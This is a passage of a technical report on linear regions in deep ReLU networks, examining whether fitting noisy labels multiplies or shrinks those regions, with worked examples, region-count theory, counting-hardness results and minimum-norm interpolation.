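# Linear regions in deep ReLU networks that overfit noise

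## Linear regions, noise and the claim being tested

A ReLU network is a neural network built from rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Both cases are linear, so the whole network computes a function made of flat pieces joined along creases. Each piece covers one part of the input space, called a linear region. Since 2014, the number of these regions has been a standard measure of how complicated a function a network can represent.

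A common intuition ties the regions to overfitting, in which a network matches its training examples but predicts new ones badly. Real data contain errors, and a network that reproduces every error has to bend its function to reach each wrong value. Every bend needs a crease. On this view, an overfitted network must have divided its input space into tiny regions, especially around the bad examples. Joyce and Verschelde (2025) gave a recent version of this argument in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*. They plotted every region of some small networks trained on a very difficult target and found "clusters of tiny linear regions" near the centre. They thought this was consistent with the idea that overfitting puts too much emphasis on noise.

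### Neurons, layers and errors

A neuron receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. If the sum is larger than a threshold, the neuron is on and outputs the excess; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Its output is therefore max(0, z(x) − b), where x is the input to the network, z(x) is the neuron's weighted sum and b is the threshold. Many authors call b a bias and write it with the opposite sign. Neurons that receive the same numbers form a layer, and their outputs are the inputs to the next layer. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The layers before the final output are called hidden layers.

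During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and thresholds in small steps to reduce the training error, which is the average mismatch between the network's outputs and the known targets for a set of examples. Test error is the same average over examples that the algorithm never used. In *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) say that a network interpolates when it fits the training data perfectly or nearly so, and that it has overfitted when it fits them but does not generalise to new data. They add that modern networks usually have enough neurons to interpolate, so good networks differ from bad ones in how they behave away from the training points. This definition of overfitting depends on test error and does not mention regions, so whether overfitted networks have a characteristic region pattern has to be tested.

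### Three neurons and one bad point

Take a single input x and five training examples, at x = −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, with targets 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the true value is 0 everywhere and the lone 1 is a recording error. Three hidden neurons are enough to fit all five:

- A = max(0, x)
- B = max(0, x − 1)
- C = max(0, x − 2)

Let the network's output be A − 2B + C. The neurons switch on at 0, 1 and 2, and these are the breakpoints.

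| Inputs | Neurons on | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | A | x | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | A, B | 2 − x | −1 |
| x above 2 | A, B, C | 0 | 0 |

The graph is a tent with its peak on the bad point. There are four regions and the training error is zero.

Moving the thresholds to 0.9, 1 and 1.1 and changing the output weights from 1, −2, 1 to 10, −20, 10 makes the tent narrower. The network still has four regions and still fits all five examples, but the two regions under the tent shrink from length 1 to length 0.1, and their slopes steepen from 1 to 10. Over an interval of length 10 that contains both tents, the mean squared gap between the output and the true value falls from about 0.067 to about 0.007, because new inputs seldom land on the narrower spike. This example doesn't show which tent training would produce, but it does show that, even in a network of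 three neurons, the number of regions can stay the same while the regions shrink, the function gets steeper and the predictions improve.

A first-layer neuron on a single input can supply only one breakpoint, but a neuron in a deeper layer can supply more. If the wide tent feeds into a further neuron with threshold 0.5, that neuron switches on at x = 0.5 and off again at x = 1.5, because its input rises and then falls. Repeated folding of this kind is why the largest possible region count can grow exponentially with depth, and why one might expect deep networks to divide the input into more regions.

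### How later boundaries bend

With two inputs, a first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line, but a second-layer neuron can switch along a bent one. Suppose two first-layer neurons compute max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), so that their boundaries are the two axes, and a second-layer neuron switches on when the sum of their outputs exceeds 1. In the upper right quarter of the plane, both first-layer neurons are on, and the second-layer boundary is the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1). In the upper left quarter, only the second neuron is on, and the boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. In the lower right quarter, only the first is on, and the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1. In the lower left quarter, both are off and the sum is zero, so there is no boundary. The second-layer boundary therefore bends at the two points where it crosses an axis.

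Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the same rule holds generally. For all but exceptional parameter settings, a later neuron's boundary is one flat sheet inside each cell cut by the earlier layers, and it can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary. Very close to a typical input, a deep network's partition therefore looks like an ordinary arrangement of straight cuts, and the effect of depth shows only over longer distances.

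### Linear regions and activation regions

An activation region is the set of inputs that switch the same neurons on and the same neurons off. A linear region is a connected part of the input space on which the network computes a single linear function (strictly an affine one, since it may include a constant). No neuron switches on or off within an activation region, so the function is linear there. A neuron can switch within a linear region in two situations, both of which Hanin and Rolnick describe.

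One is a layer whose neurons all output zero. In the example with the bent boundary, the two axes and the bent line make seven activation regions. If the second-layer neuron is the network's only route to the output, the network outputs zero everywhere on the inner side of the bent line, whatever the first-layer neurons are doing. The four activation regions there merge into one linear region, so the network has only four linear regions.

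In the other case, the slopes on both sides happen to be equal. The neurons max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x) both switch at x = 1, in opposite directions. Subtracting the second from the first gives x − 1 on both sides, so the activation pattern changes but the linear function stays the same.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, treat the two kinds of region as identical because neighbouring activation regions share a slope only for a vanishingly small set of parameters. That is right when the slopes match by coincidence, since the slightest change to the weights makes them differ. But a match caused by a silent layer can survive such changes. In the bent-line example, the zero region remains after a small change to every weight. This probably matters little in wide networks, where a whole layer rarely goes silent, and their formula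 for region density counts only neurons with an open path to the output anyway.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use. One small network in their paper has seven, five, four or three regions, depending on the definition. Some definitions count activation patterns, including patterns that occur only on a line or at a point. One doesn't require a region to be connected, so it would count the tent's two outer regions as one, for a total of three. The survey by Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, uses "linear region" for what this report calls an activation region. Counts can be safely compared within one study, but small differences between two studies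 may not be meaningful.

### Distance to the nearest boundary

Counting regions in a large network is usually hopeless, but finding out how close a given input lies to a boundary is easy. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, use this formula:

distance from x to the nearest boundary = minimum over all neurons of |z(x) − b| / ‖∇z(x)‖

The numerator is the gap between the neuron's weighted sum and its threshold. The denominator is the length of the gradient of z, which is how fast the sum changes per unit step in the steepest direction. Their ratio is the shortest step that would flip the neuron if the sum kept changing at its present rate. That rate stays constant until some neuron flips, so the smallest ratio across neurons is exactly the length of the shortest step that flips any of them.

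In the bent-line example, each first-layer neuron has a ratio of 0.6 at the point (0.6, 0.6). For the second-layer neuron, the sum is 1.2, the threshold is 1 and the gradient length is √2, so the ratio is 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. This is the smallest ratio, so the nearest boundary is the diagonal. At (0.1, 0.1), the formula gives 0.1, the distance to either axis. But the second-layer neuron is off there, so the output is zero on both sides of the axis, and the nearest place where the slope changes is the diagonal, about 0.57 away. Hanin and Rolnick deal with this in their proofs by including only neurons that have an open path to the output. Without that restriction, the formula measures the distance to the edge of the activation region, which can be shorter than the distance to the edge of the linear region.

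The distance to a boundary can be small because a neuron's sum is near its threshold or because the sum changes steeply with the input. The formula does not include the weight that the output places on the neuron, so a boundary where the slope changes by a millionth counts as much as one where it reverses. A short distance is therefore weak evidence that the function is rough.

### Noise and fine detail

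Label noise is random error in the training targets, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog" or a measurement shifted by chance. The true target can also vary quickly, and a finite sample may not show whether noise or real variation produced a given value. The lone 1 at x = 1 could be an error or the top of a real peak narrow enough to miss the other four examples. The five examples alone are not enough to tell which, but repeating the measurement or taking more nearby would be.

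The plots by Joyce and Verschelde are an example. Their difficult target was sin(tan(x/2)) · sin(tan(y/2)), sampled without error on a grid with spacing 0.1. Between x = 3.0 and x = 3.1, tan(x/2) rises from about 14 to about 48, so sin(tan(x/2)) goes through more than five full cycles between samples. Samples from that part of the grid are effectively random. The data therefore contained variation too fast for the grid to capture, but no noise for the networks to emphasise.

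This limits what a map of regions can show about overfitting. Training uses only the examples, so if an error and a real peak lead to the same examples, the same training run gives the same network with the same regions, and only the test error differs. If the peak is real and two units wide, the wide tent predicts well and the narrow one badly, the reverse of their ranking when the peak was an error. Experiments on noise therefore have to add it deliberately, usually by randomising a known share of the labels, so that the experimenter knows which points are false.

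### Five claims

The intuition contains at least five claims, which need different evidence.

1. **Fitting noise creates more regions.** The test is a comparison of one architecture trained on clean and on corrupted labels. A network has many regions before training begins, so a large count at the end shows little without the count at the start.

2. **The regions are smaller near the data, or near the noisy points.** These are two claims already. Boundaries might gather around all training examples alike, in which case they would say nothing about which labels are wrong.

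3. **Depth strengthens the effect.** The fair comparison holds the number of neurons fixed, since adding layers of the same width also adds neurons.

4. **Small regions mean poor generalisation.** Patel and Montúfar start from the Occam's-razor heuristic that training should end in a simple function, and take the density of regions around the data as a measure of simplicity. Against this, *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) reports directions in input space along which region density is unsuited to telling networks that generalise from networks that memorise.

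5. **Overfitting amplifies noise.** This can mean that the test error exceeds the noise that the network fitted, or that fitting the noise made the function steep. The narrow tent is steep and has a low test error, so the two meanings need separate names. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* also separates large models that interpolate noise harmlessly from models that overfit it harmfully, and finds both lower nonlinearity and lower test error in the harmless group.

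More regions in the same space must be smaller on average, but the regions around noisy examples can also shrink without any change in the total number. The claim about number and the claim about size are therefore different. Suppose a network divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 100 regions. Their mean length is 0.01 wherever the 99 breakpoints lie. Moving two breakpoints next to each of ten noisy examples, one 0.001 to either side, changes neither the number of regions nor their mean length, but it puts each noisy example in a region of width 0.002. Those ten regions cover 2% of the interval, so a survey at random inputs would almost always miss them.

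Trained networks have uneven partitions. In one small network, Hanin and Rolnick found that the distance from an input to its nearest boundary varied over many orders of magnitude. The unevenness can also shift during training. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reports that boundaries moved away from the training points late in training and collected where the predicted class changes. Boundaries can therefore crowd together in one place while the total number of regions stays steady, so local crowding is not evidence that the total has grown.

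The best-known statement of the crowding idea is a conjecture by Hanin and Rolnick in 2019. While training networks on handwritten digits, they saw the typical distance to a boundary first grow and then shrink. They connected this with an earlier argument by Arpit and colleagues that networks learn general patterns first and memorise individual samples later. On that reading, the early growth reflects generalisation, whereas "memorization would suggest smaller regions are fit to individual data points." They called this "speculation", and the caution was warranted because they had not corrupted the labels in those runs. The distances also behaved much the same at random inputs as at training or test examples, which is not what one would expect if boundaries were closing in on individual training points. Testing the conjecture required training the same network on true and on false labels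 and comparing the distances at the falsely labelled examples.

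## How many regions noise requires and depth allows in theory

For networks with a single input variable, it is nearly true that fitting noise requires adding linear regions. Image classifiers have hundreds of input variables or more, and at that size some networks can fit noise without adding regions. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether noise creates regions in image classifiers.

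### One input

If n examples lie along a line with labels alternating between +1 and −1, the output of a network that gets every sign right must cross zero at least n − 1 times, once between each pair of neighbours. A linear piece can cross zero only once, so the network needs at least n − 1 pieces. Yang and Yang (2026) use this count as a step in a longer proof in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*. A zigzag that turns at every example except the first and the last has exactly n − 1 pieces, so the minimum is attainable.

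Alternating labels require the most pieces. Labels from a fair coin change between neighbours about half the time, so 1,000 of them require about 500 pieces. If the true label is +1 everywhere and noise flips ten scattered examples, each flip adds two crossings. The network needs at least 20 pieces to fit these labels, while one piece would fit the clean labels. With real-valued targets, three noisy points almost never lie on a line, so each piece can pass through at most two examples, and n examples need at least n/2 pieces.

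These are minimums. A network that begins training with 1,000 pieces may be able to fit all of this noise by moving its existing breakpoints.

### Many inputs

A linear function of d inputs has d + 1 adjustable numbers (a slope for each input and a constant), so it can take any values at d + 1 points in general position. General position means that no three points lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. With two inputs, for instance, a plane can pass through any three heights above the corners of a triangle. A network that takes 28-by-28-pixel images has 784 inputs, so it could fit arbitrary targets on 785 images in general position without any region boundaries.

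When there are only two classes, the function has to get only the sign right, and one linear function can handle more points. Thomas Cover worked out how many more in 1965. In the version that *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives, a linear function can reproduce at most this many labellings of m points in d dimensions:

2 × [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Points in general position reach the maximum. For example, the four corners of a square have 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 such labellings out of 16. The other two give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

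Dividing the formula by the 2^m possible labellings gives the share that a linear function can fit, which equals the chance of at most d heads in m − 1 fair coin tosses. For 1,000 points in 784 dimensions, the chance that no linear function fits a random labelling is the chance of at least 785 heads in 999 tosses, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁷. One region is therefore enough for practically any random labels on those points. The share that a linear function can fit falls to one half at 1,570 points and is practically zero at 10,000.

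Real images are not in general position. The corner pixels of handwritten digits are almost always black and neighbouring pixels tend to match, so the images occupy a thin part of the 784-dimensional space. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) explains that when points lie in a flat subspace, Cover's count still applies with the subspace's dimension in place of the full dimension. If the 1,000 points spanned only 400 dimensions, a linear function could fit fewer than one in a billion random labellings.

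*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's theorem to data of this kind. Its upper bound on the number of labellings depends on the rank, which is the number of dimensions that the points span. Its lower bound depends on the Kruskal rank, which is the largest k such that every k of the points are linearly independent. The Kruskal rank can be far lower than the rank. For example, if one image is an exact brighter copy of another and the linear function has no constant term, the Kruskal rank is 1 and the lower bound is only two labellings. How much noise a network can fit within one region therefore depends on the data set, and the figures for general position are optimistic for real images.

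Fitting noise on N examples never requires more than N + 1 linear regions, whatever the input dimension. Yang and Yang recall a result by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that a network with one hidden layer and 2N + d parameters can reproduce any labels on N distinct points in d dimensions. Such a network can use d weights to project the points onto a line, then N thresholds and N output weights to fit the labels in order along that line. The region boundaries are N parallel hyperplanes, which divide the input space into at most N + 1 regions.

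### The sawtooth

Depth can supply far more pieces than noise demands. The standard example comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, and it starts from a function that three neurons can compute:

m(x) = max(0, 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½))

This is a single tooth that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose a second copy of the same three neurons takes this output as its input. As x goes from 0 to ½, the first copy's output goes from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a whole tooth. As x goes from ½ to 1, the first copy's output returns to 0, so the second copy traces the tooth again in reverse. Two copies give two teeth, three give four, and each further copy doubles the number.

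According to Hanin and Rolnick, a deep ReLU network can compute a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth using 3n + 4 neurons. For n = 10, 34 neurons produce 1,024 teeth. Each tooth has two sides, so the function has 2,048 linear pieces between 0 and 1, separated by 2,047 breakpoints. A network with a single hidden layer gets at most one breakpoint from each neuron, so it needs at least 2,047 neurons for the same function, about 60 times as many.

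The reason is that adding two piecewise linear functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, whereas feeding one into the other can multiply them. A layer adds and a stack of layers composes. Telgarsky used this to prove a limit on fitting. Take n evenly spaced points with alternating labels and any network with l layers of m ReLU neurons. The share of points that it gets wrong is at least

(n − 4(2m)^l) / 3n

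On 2,048 points, a single layer of 100 neurons gets at least 20% wrong, while a network of eleven stacked copies of the tooth, with 33 neurons in total, gets every point right.

### Folding with several inputs

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes the same mechanism as folding. Taking the absolute value of both coordinates folds the plane along its two axes, so that all four quadrants land on one. Later layers receive the same input from matching points in the four quadrants, so any boundary they add in the folded quadrant appears in all four quadrants of the original plane.

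One layer can fold its input space many times. In the construction, a group of p neurons computes a zigzag that runs between 0 and 1 p times, so it maps p stretches of one input onto the same interval. A layer with d inputs and n neurons gives each input ⌊n/d⌋ neurons, and so maps ⌊n/d⌋^d cells onto the same cell. The next layer folds the result again. The last layer cuts the folded cell with straight boundaries, and every cell that was folded onto it receives the same cuts.

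Take a ReLU network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons each. Each of the first two layers can divide its input into 16² = 256 cells and map them all onto the same set of outputs, which makes 256² = 65,536 cells in all. The last layer can cut each cell into 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 regions, so some setting of the weights gives at least 65,536 × 529 = 34,668,544 regions. A single layer with the same 96 neurons can produce at most 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657.

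These regions are copies of one another. Montúfar and colleagues remark that the copying makes the function rigid, and suggest that this may help deep networks to generalise. The rigidity also makes noise harder to fit. If the last layer makes a bump to fit one mislabelled example, the same bump appears in every cell of the stack, including cells where the labels are correct.

The sawtooth is also very steep. Its weights are only 2 and 4, but the slope doubles with each copy and reaches 2,048 up or down after eleven. Telgarsky observed that a standard statistical analysis based on the steepest slope could erase the advantage of depth. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) makes this more precise with a norm that measures the size of the weights needed to represent a function. For L copies of the tooth, the norm is at least (2^L − 1) × 2^L at any depth, or about 4.2 million for eleven copies,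 so depth reduces it little or not at all.

### How fragile the sawtooth is

Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the sawtooth network's weights and thresholds, and most of the structure disappeared. They concluded that weight settings near the exponential maximum are numerically unstable.

A simpler disturbance, lowering the peak of every copy of the tooth from 1 to 0.9, shows why. Each copy folds its input at ½, so a stretch of the function gains a new fold only if it passes through ½. With lower peaks, some stretches lie entirely on one side of ½, and the next copy doesn't fold them. Tracking the stretches through eleven copies gives 1,134 pieces instead of 2,048. If every copy peaks at ½ or lower, the copies after the first add no folds, and the function has only two pieces.

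But the structure can survive a small enough error. With peaks at 0.9995, all 2,048 pieces remain. Montúfar and colleagues proved this in general. Every region has some volume, so a sufficiently small change to the weights cannot remove it. Weights drawn at random from a bounded range therefore have a positive, though possibly tiny, chance of reaching any attainable region count. The two papers are consistent because the change may have to be very small. In the tooth example, the tolerated error in the peak roughly halves with each added copy.

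### Memorising arbitrary labels

The sawtooth suits alternating labels because they repeat. To memorise random labels, which have no repeating pattern, a network has to control its linear pieces separately. A network of width W and depth L has about W²L parameters.

Yang and Yang explain that memorising real-valued targets takes about one parameter per example. When N inputs are fixed and the network's P parameters vary, the N outputs trace out a set with at most P dimensions. The possible targets fill all N dimensions, so P must be at least N. Depth does not reduce this requirement, so for a network of width W and depth L, W²L has to be of order N.

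For a fixed set of class labels, depth does help. Yang and Yang construct networks that memorise any N examples with W²L² of order N, for suitable widths and depths, provided the closest examples are not extremely close together. Thin, deep networks need only about √(N log N) parameters. For a million examples that is roughly 3,700, before a constant factor that may be large. The construction has three parts:

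1. The first part projects all the examples onto a line and spreads them out until each has a different whole-number part.
2. The next part divides the line into blocks. For each block it supplies two long binary numbers, one that lists the positions of the block's examples and one that lists their labels.
3. The last part reads the digits back a few at a time, compares each stored position with the input and outputs the label that goes with the match.

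This is effectively a lookup table in the binary digits of the weights. Ordinary training is unlikely to find such a solution because a label may be stored so many binary places down that a slight change to the weight would corrupt it.

The same paper shows that a thin, deep network can have enough pieces to fit noise but too little freedom to put them where arbitrary labels require. A network with one input, width W and depth L has at most (W + 1)^L pieces, so at fixed width, a depth proportional to log N allows enough pieces for any labelling of N points. But memorising every possible labelling takes a depth of at least order √(N/log N), which is far larger when N is large. The maximum region count of such a network is therefore a poor guide to how much noise it can fit.

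### The average network

The sawtooth and the lookup table need weights that someone chose carefully. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many activation regions a network has when its weights and thresholds are random. For a network with d inputs and at least d neurons, they proved that in any sufficiently large cube

expected regions per unit of volume ≤ (T × neurons)^d / d!

The constant T depends on how steep the neurons' sums are and how concentrated the thresholds are. Depth enters the formula only through T.

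The argument is easiest to follow with one input, on an interval from a to b.

1. Wherever one activation region ends and another begins, some neuron's weighted sum z(x) equals its threshold. The number of regions is therefore at most 1 plus the total number of solutions to z(x) = threshold, over all neurons.
2. For one neuron, the number of solutions is the number of times that the graph of z crosses a horizontal line at the height of the threshold.
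3. The threshold is random. Averaged over possible heights, the number of crossings depends on how far z travels up and down in total, which is the integral of |z′(x)| from a to b. If no height has a probability density above C_bias, the expected number of crossings is at most C_bias times that distance.
4. If the average steepness of z is at most C_grad at every input, the expected distance is at most C_grad × (b − a).
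5. Adding up the neurons gives at most 1 + C_bias × C_grad × (b − a) × neurons expected regions.

Step 3 limits how many breakpoints depth can produce on average. Suppose a deep neuron's sum zigzags 100 times between 0.49 and 0.51. A threshold inside that band would give 100 breakpoints, but a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 lands there only 2% of the time. The expected number is therefore 2, the same as for a single sweep from 0 to 1 and back. To get many breakpoints on average, either the sum has to swing many times over a wide range, which makes it steep, or the threshold has to fall in the narrow band where the sum oscillates, which takes coordination. The sawtooth is steep, since its output travels a total distance of 2,048 over an interval of length 1.

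With more inputs, the same argument limits the number of boundaries along any straight line. If that number is proportional to the number of neurons in each of d directions, this suggests that the total number of regions grows like neurons^d. The d! also appears for a single hidden layer, where m neurons give about m^d/d! regions when m is much larger than d. Hanin and Rolnick argue less formally that, with the usual starting weights, each neuron adds about the same number of regions whichever layer it is in. Deep and shallow networks with equal numbers of neurons should therefore start with similar numbers of regions. The figures for 96 neurons and two inputs are as follows.

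| Case | Regions |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 96, maximum | 4,657 |
| Three hidden layers of 32, reachable by folding | at least 34,668,544 |
| Three hidden layers of 32, random weights | about 4,600 expected |
| Any arrangement, one region per on-off pattern | at most 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸ |

Fitting 1,000 noisy examples in the plane requires at most 1,001 regions, and a random network of this size already has more than that. The regions may not be in the right places, but the theory does not imply that their number has to rise.

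The theorem is much weaker for images. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound becomes 2^neurons per unit of volume, which is no better than counting every on-off pattern. A single layer of 96 neurons with 784 inputs and random weights has 2⁹⁶ regions, because its boundaries cross in every combination. Fitting the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, never requires more than 60,001 regions. For such networks, the informative predictions are about the number of regions along a line or across a plane.

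### How training on noise could break the bound

The theorem allows weights and thresholds to depend on one another, so it can apply to trained networks as well as random ones. It has four conditions:

- The weights have a probability density, so no exact setting has a positive probability.
- The thresholds remain continuously random even when all the weights and the other thresholds are known.
- The steepness of every neuron's sum has moments bounded by powers of C_grad, at every input.
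- The joint density of any k thresholds, given everything else, is at most C_bias to the power k.

Training on noise can raise both C_grad and C_bias. If two examples lie 0.01 apart and have targets +1 and −1, the output has to change by 2 over that distance, so its slope must reach at least 200 somewhere between them. Steep outputs can come from steep neurons, which raise C_grad. Training can also move thresholds to specific places near the data. If many random starts end with nearly the same thresholds, their distribution becomes narrow and C_bias grows. In both cases the theorem still holds, but its constant is so large that the bound no longer rules anything out.

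Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that the constants are not guaranteed to stay bounded during training. They believe that C_grad stays bounded in very wide networks, whose weights barely move, but say they had not checked all the details. For ordinary networks, they rely on measured region counts, which stayed close to their starting values even with random labels.

A large constant also does not necessarily mean a large total number of regions. Multiplying every threshold by the same factor enlarges or shrinks the whole pattern of regions without adding or removing any. Hanin and Rolnick started their networks with thresholds of standard deviation 0.001, which crowds the boundaries near the origin and makes C_bias about 400, but the total is the same as with thresholds a thousand times larger.

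### Expected counts along a whole line

The theorem bounds the number of regions only within a cube. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) gives the expected number of breakpoints across the whole input line for networks with one input and random weights on the usual scale. As the layers become very wide, this number divided by the number of neurons approaches 1. A neuron in a later layer may add no breakpoints or several, but on average it adds one, as a first-layer neuron does.

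Almost all of these breakpoints reach the output. A breakpoint disappears only if every neuron in the next layer is off at that input, and each is off with probability one half. For a layer of 32 neurons, that happens about once in four billion cases.

Their formula also implies that if the thresholds have standard deviation σ, a neuron in layer ℓ has half of its expected breakpoints within σ√(ℓ/2) of zero, which is σ in layer 2 and 2σ in layer 8. In a random network on one input, deeper neurons therefore spread their breakpoints over a wider range but don't produce more of them. Near zero, where the first layer's breakpoints are densest, deeper layers each contribute fewer, so depth by itself doesn't break the input into ever finer pieces in these networks.

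### Why exact counts are hard

None of these results gives the number of regions in a particular trained network. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting them exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast method would also solve a large class of counting problems that have no known fast method. Checking whether a network has more than one linear region is easy with one hidden layer but NP-complete with two.

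The proof turns a logic formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere except in small cubes around the points that represent solutions. The network has one linear region if the formula has no solution, and more than one otherwise. A fast way to tell these cases apart would therefore also solve the logic problem quickly. The idea extends to networks with three hidden layers and n inputs, where any formula with a solution gives at least 2ⁿ + 1 regions and a formula without one still gives a single region. Even a rough estimate of the count would separate the two cases, so approximating it is also NP-hard.

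One of their results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Under that assumption, no method can count the regions of networks with n inputs and two or more hidden layers in 2^o(n) time, meaning time that grows more slowly than any exponential in n. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow described that month in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Anthropic also posted a refutation that month, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT". The lower bound on counting time is therefore no longer supported, although neither refutation provides a fast way to count regions. The NP-hardness, #P-hardness and approximation results still hold because they do not depend on the hypothesis. They rule out efficient algorithms only if P differs from NP, or under the corresponding assumption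 for counting problems, and P versus NP remains open.

These are all worst-case results about networks built to be difficult. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that regions may be easier to count in networks trained by gradient descent, since there is evidence that these networks have fewer of them. A program can count the regions of a small network, or those that a line or plane crosses in a larger network's input space, by adding neurons one at a time and recording which existing regions each neuron splits.

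## Where interpolating networks bend and how much noise they pass on in theory

The simplest way to fit noisy examples along a line is to join each one to the next with a straight segment. Suppose the true value is zero everywhere, the inputs are a distance h apart, and each target is an independent random error with mean zero and variance s². If two neighbours have errors a and b, the output a fraction t of the way between them is (1 − t)a + tb, and its mean square is ((1 − t)² + t²)s². This is s² at the examples and s²/2 halfway between them, and it averages (2/3)s² over the gap. The average does not depend on h, so more data do not reduce the error. The slope of the segment is (b − a)/h, and its root-mean-square size is √2 s/h, which grows without limit as the examples get closer together.

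For s = 0.1 and inputs between 0 and 1, the figures are:

| Spacing h | Regions | Typical slope | Mean squared distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 14 | 0.0067 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1,414 | 0.0067 |

At the finer spacing, the regions are a hundred times smaller and the slopes a hundred times steeper, but the predictions are no worse.

Amplifying noise in the slopes therefore need not amplify it in the errors. The joined-up line amplifies slopes without limit, but its excess error is (2/3)s², two-thirds of the noise variance. Its error against fresh noisy measurements would be (5/3)s², because those measurements add unpredictable noise of variance s².

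### What the smallest weights minimise

A wide network can fit the same examples in infinitely many ways. Theorists often study the fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Many training methods penalise large weights, and gradient descent tends to find small ones in some settings even without a penalty. For ReLU networks with real-valued targets, nobody has shown exactly which fit gradient descent reaches, so theorists use the smallest-weight fit as a stand-in for the trained network.

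Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out what small weights mean for a network with one input and one hidden layer:

1. A hidden neuron with input weight w and output weight a changes the slope of the function by |aw| at its breakpoint.
2. Doubling w and the threshold while halving a leaves the function unchanged. The cost (a² + w²)/2 is smallest when |a| = |w|, and it then equals |aw|.
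3. Added over all neurons, the smallest possible cost of a function is its total change of slope, which is the sum of the sizes of all its bends.

A correction applies if the slopes at the far left and far right add up to more than this total. Most later papers avoid this correction by giving the network an unpenalized linear term.

Three neurons could fit the one bad point with either the wide tent or the narrow one. The wide tent's slope changes by 1, 2 and 1 at its three bends, for a total of 4, and the narrow tent's changes by 10, 20 and 10, for a total of 40. Small weights favour gentle slopes, so the smallest weights give the wide tent, even though the narrow one had about a tenth of its error when the bad point was a mistake.

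Savarese and colleagues proved that joining the data points with straight lines always reaches the minimum cost. Other functions often reach it too, because one bend of size 2 has the same cost as two bends of size 1 in the same direction, or as a smooth curve made of many tiny bends. The team trained networks of 20 and 100 hidden neurons on the same ten points, and the two networks reached the same minimum cost with different functions. The cost limits a function's total bending but not its number of regions. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) extended the cost formula to functions of several inputs, which can bend along boundaries in any direction.

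### Where the breakpoints fall

In *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, Hanin (2021) described every function that reaches the minimum. The description starts from the joined-up line and the direction in which it bends at each example:

- If the line bends in opposite directions at two neighbouring examples, the network must be straight between them.
- If the line does not bend at an example, the network is straight on both sides of it.
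- If the line bends the same way at two neighbours, the network may bend between them. It has to stay inside the triangle formed by the joined-up line and the extensions of the segments on either side.

Suppose 1,000 examples have a true value of zero, and ten of them, spaced well apart, contain errors. The line joining neighbouring examples is flat except for a tent at each error, where it bends up, down and up again. Under Hanin's rules, this line is the only smallest-weight fit. Its 30 breakpoints each lie at a noisy example or one of its immediate neighbours. In this case, noise does create the regions, and they gather around the noisy points, as is commonly assumed.

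The pattern is less informative when the true function is curved. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, give the smallest number of breakpoints that can fit a set of examples. A run of r consecutive examples where the joined-up line bends the same way needs r/2 breakpoints, rounded up. For 1,000 examples, this gives:

| Targets | Fewest breakpoints |
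|---|---|
| Exact values of a straight line | 0 |
| Exact values of a parabola | 499 |
| Pure Gaussian noise, evenly spaced | roughly 770 |

The noise figure is an estimate based on how often neighbouring examples bend in the same direction, about 27% of the time. A network that fits a clean parabola exactly therefore needs about two-thirds as many breakpoints as one that fits pure noise. Many small regions near the data could come from fitting either one.

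Hanin also proved that a smallest-weight fit is never steeper than the steepest segment of the joined-up line. For m evenly spaced, noise-free samples between 0 and 1 from a function whose slope never exceeds L, this keeps the error below 2L/m everywhere. With noisy samples, the steepness of the joined-up line grows at least in proportion to m, so the error bound does not shrink with more data.

### Fewer breakpoints and taller spikes

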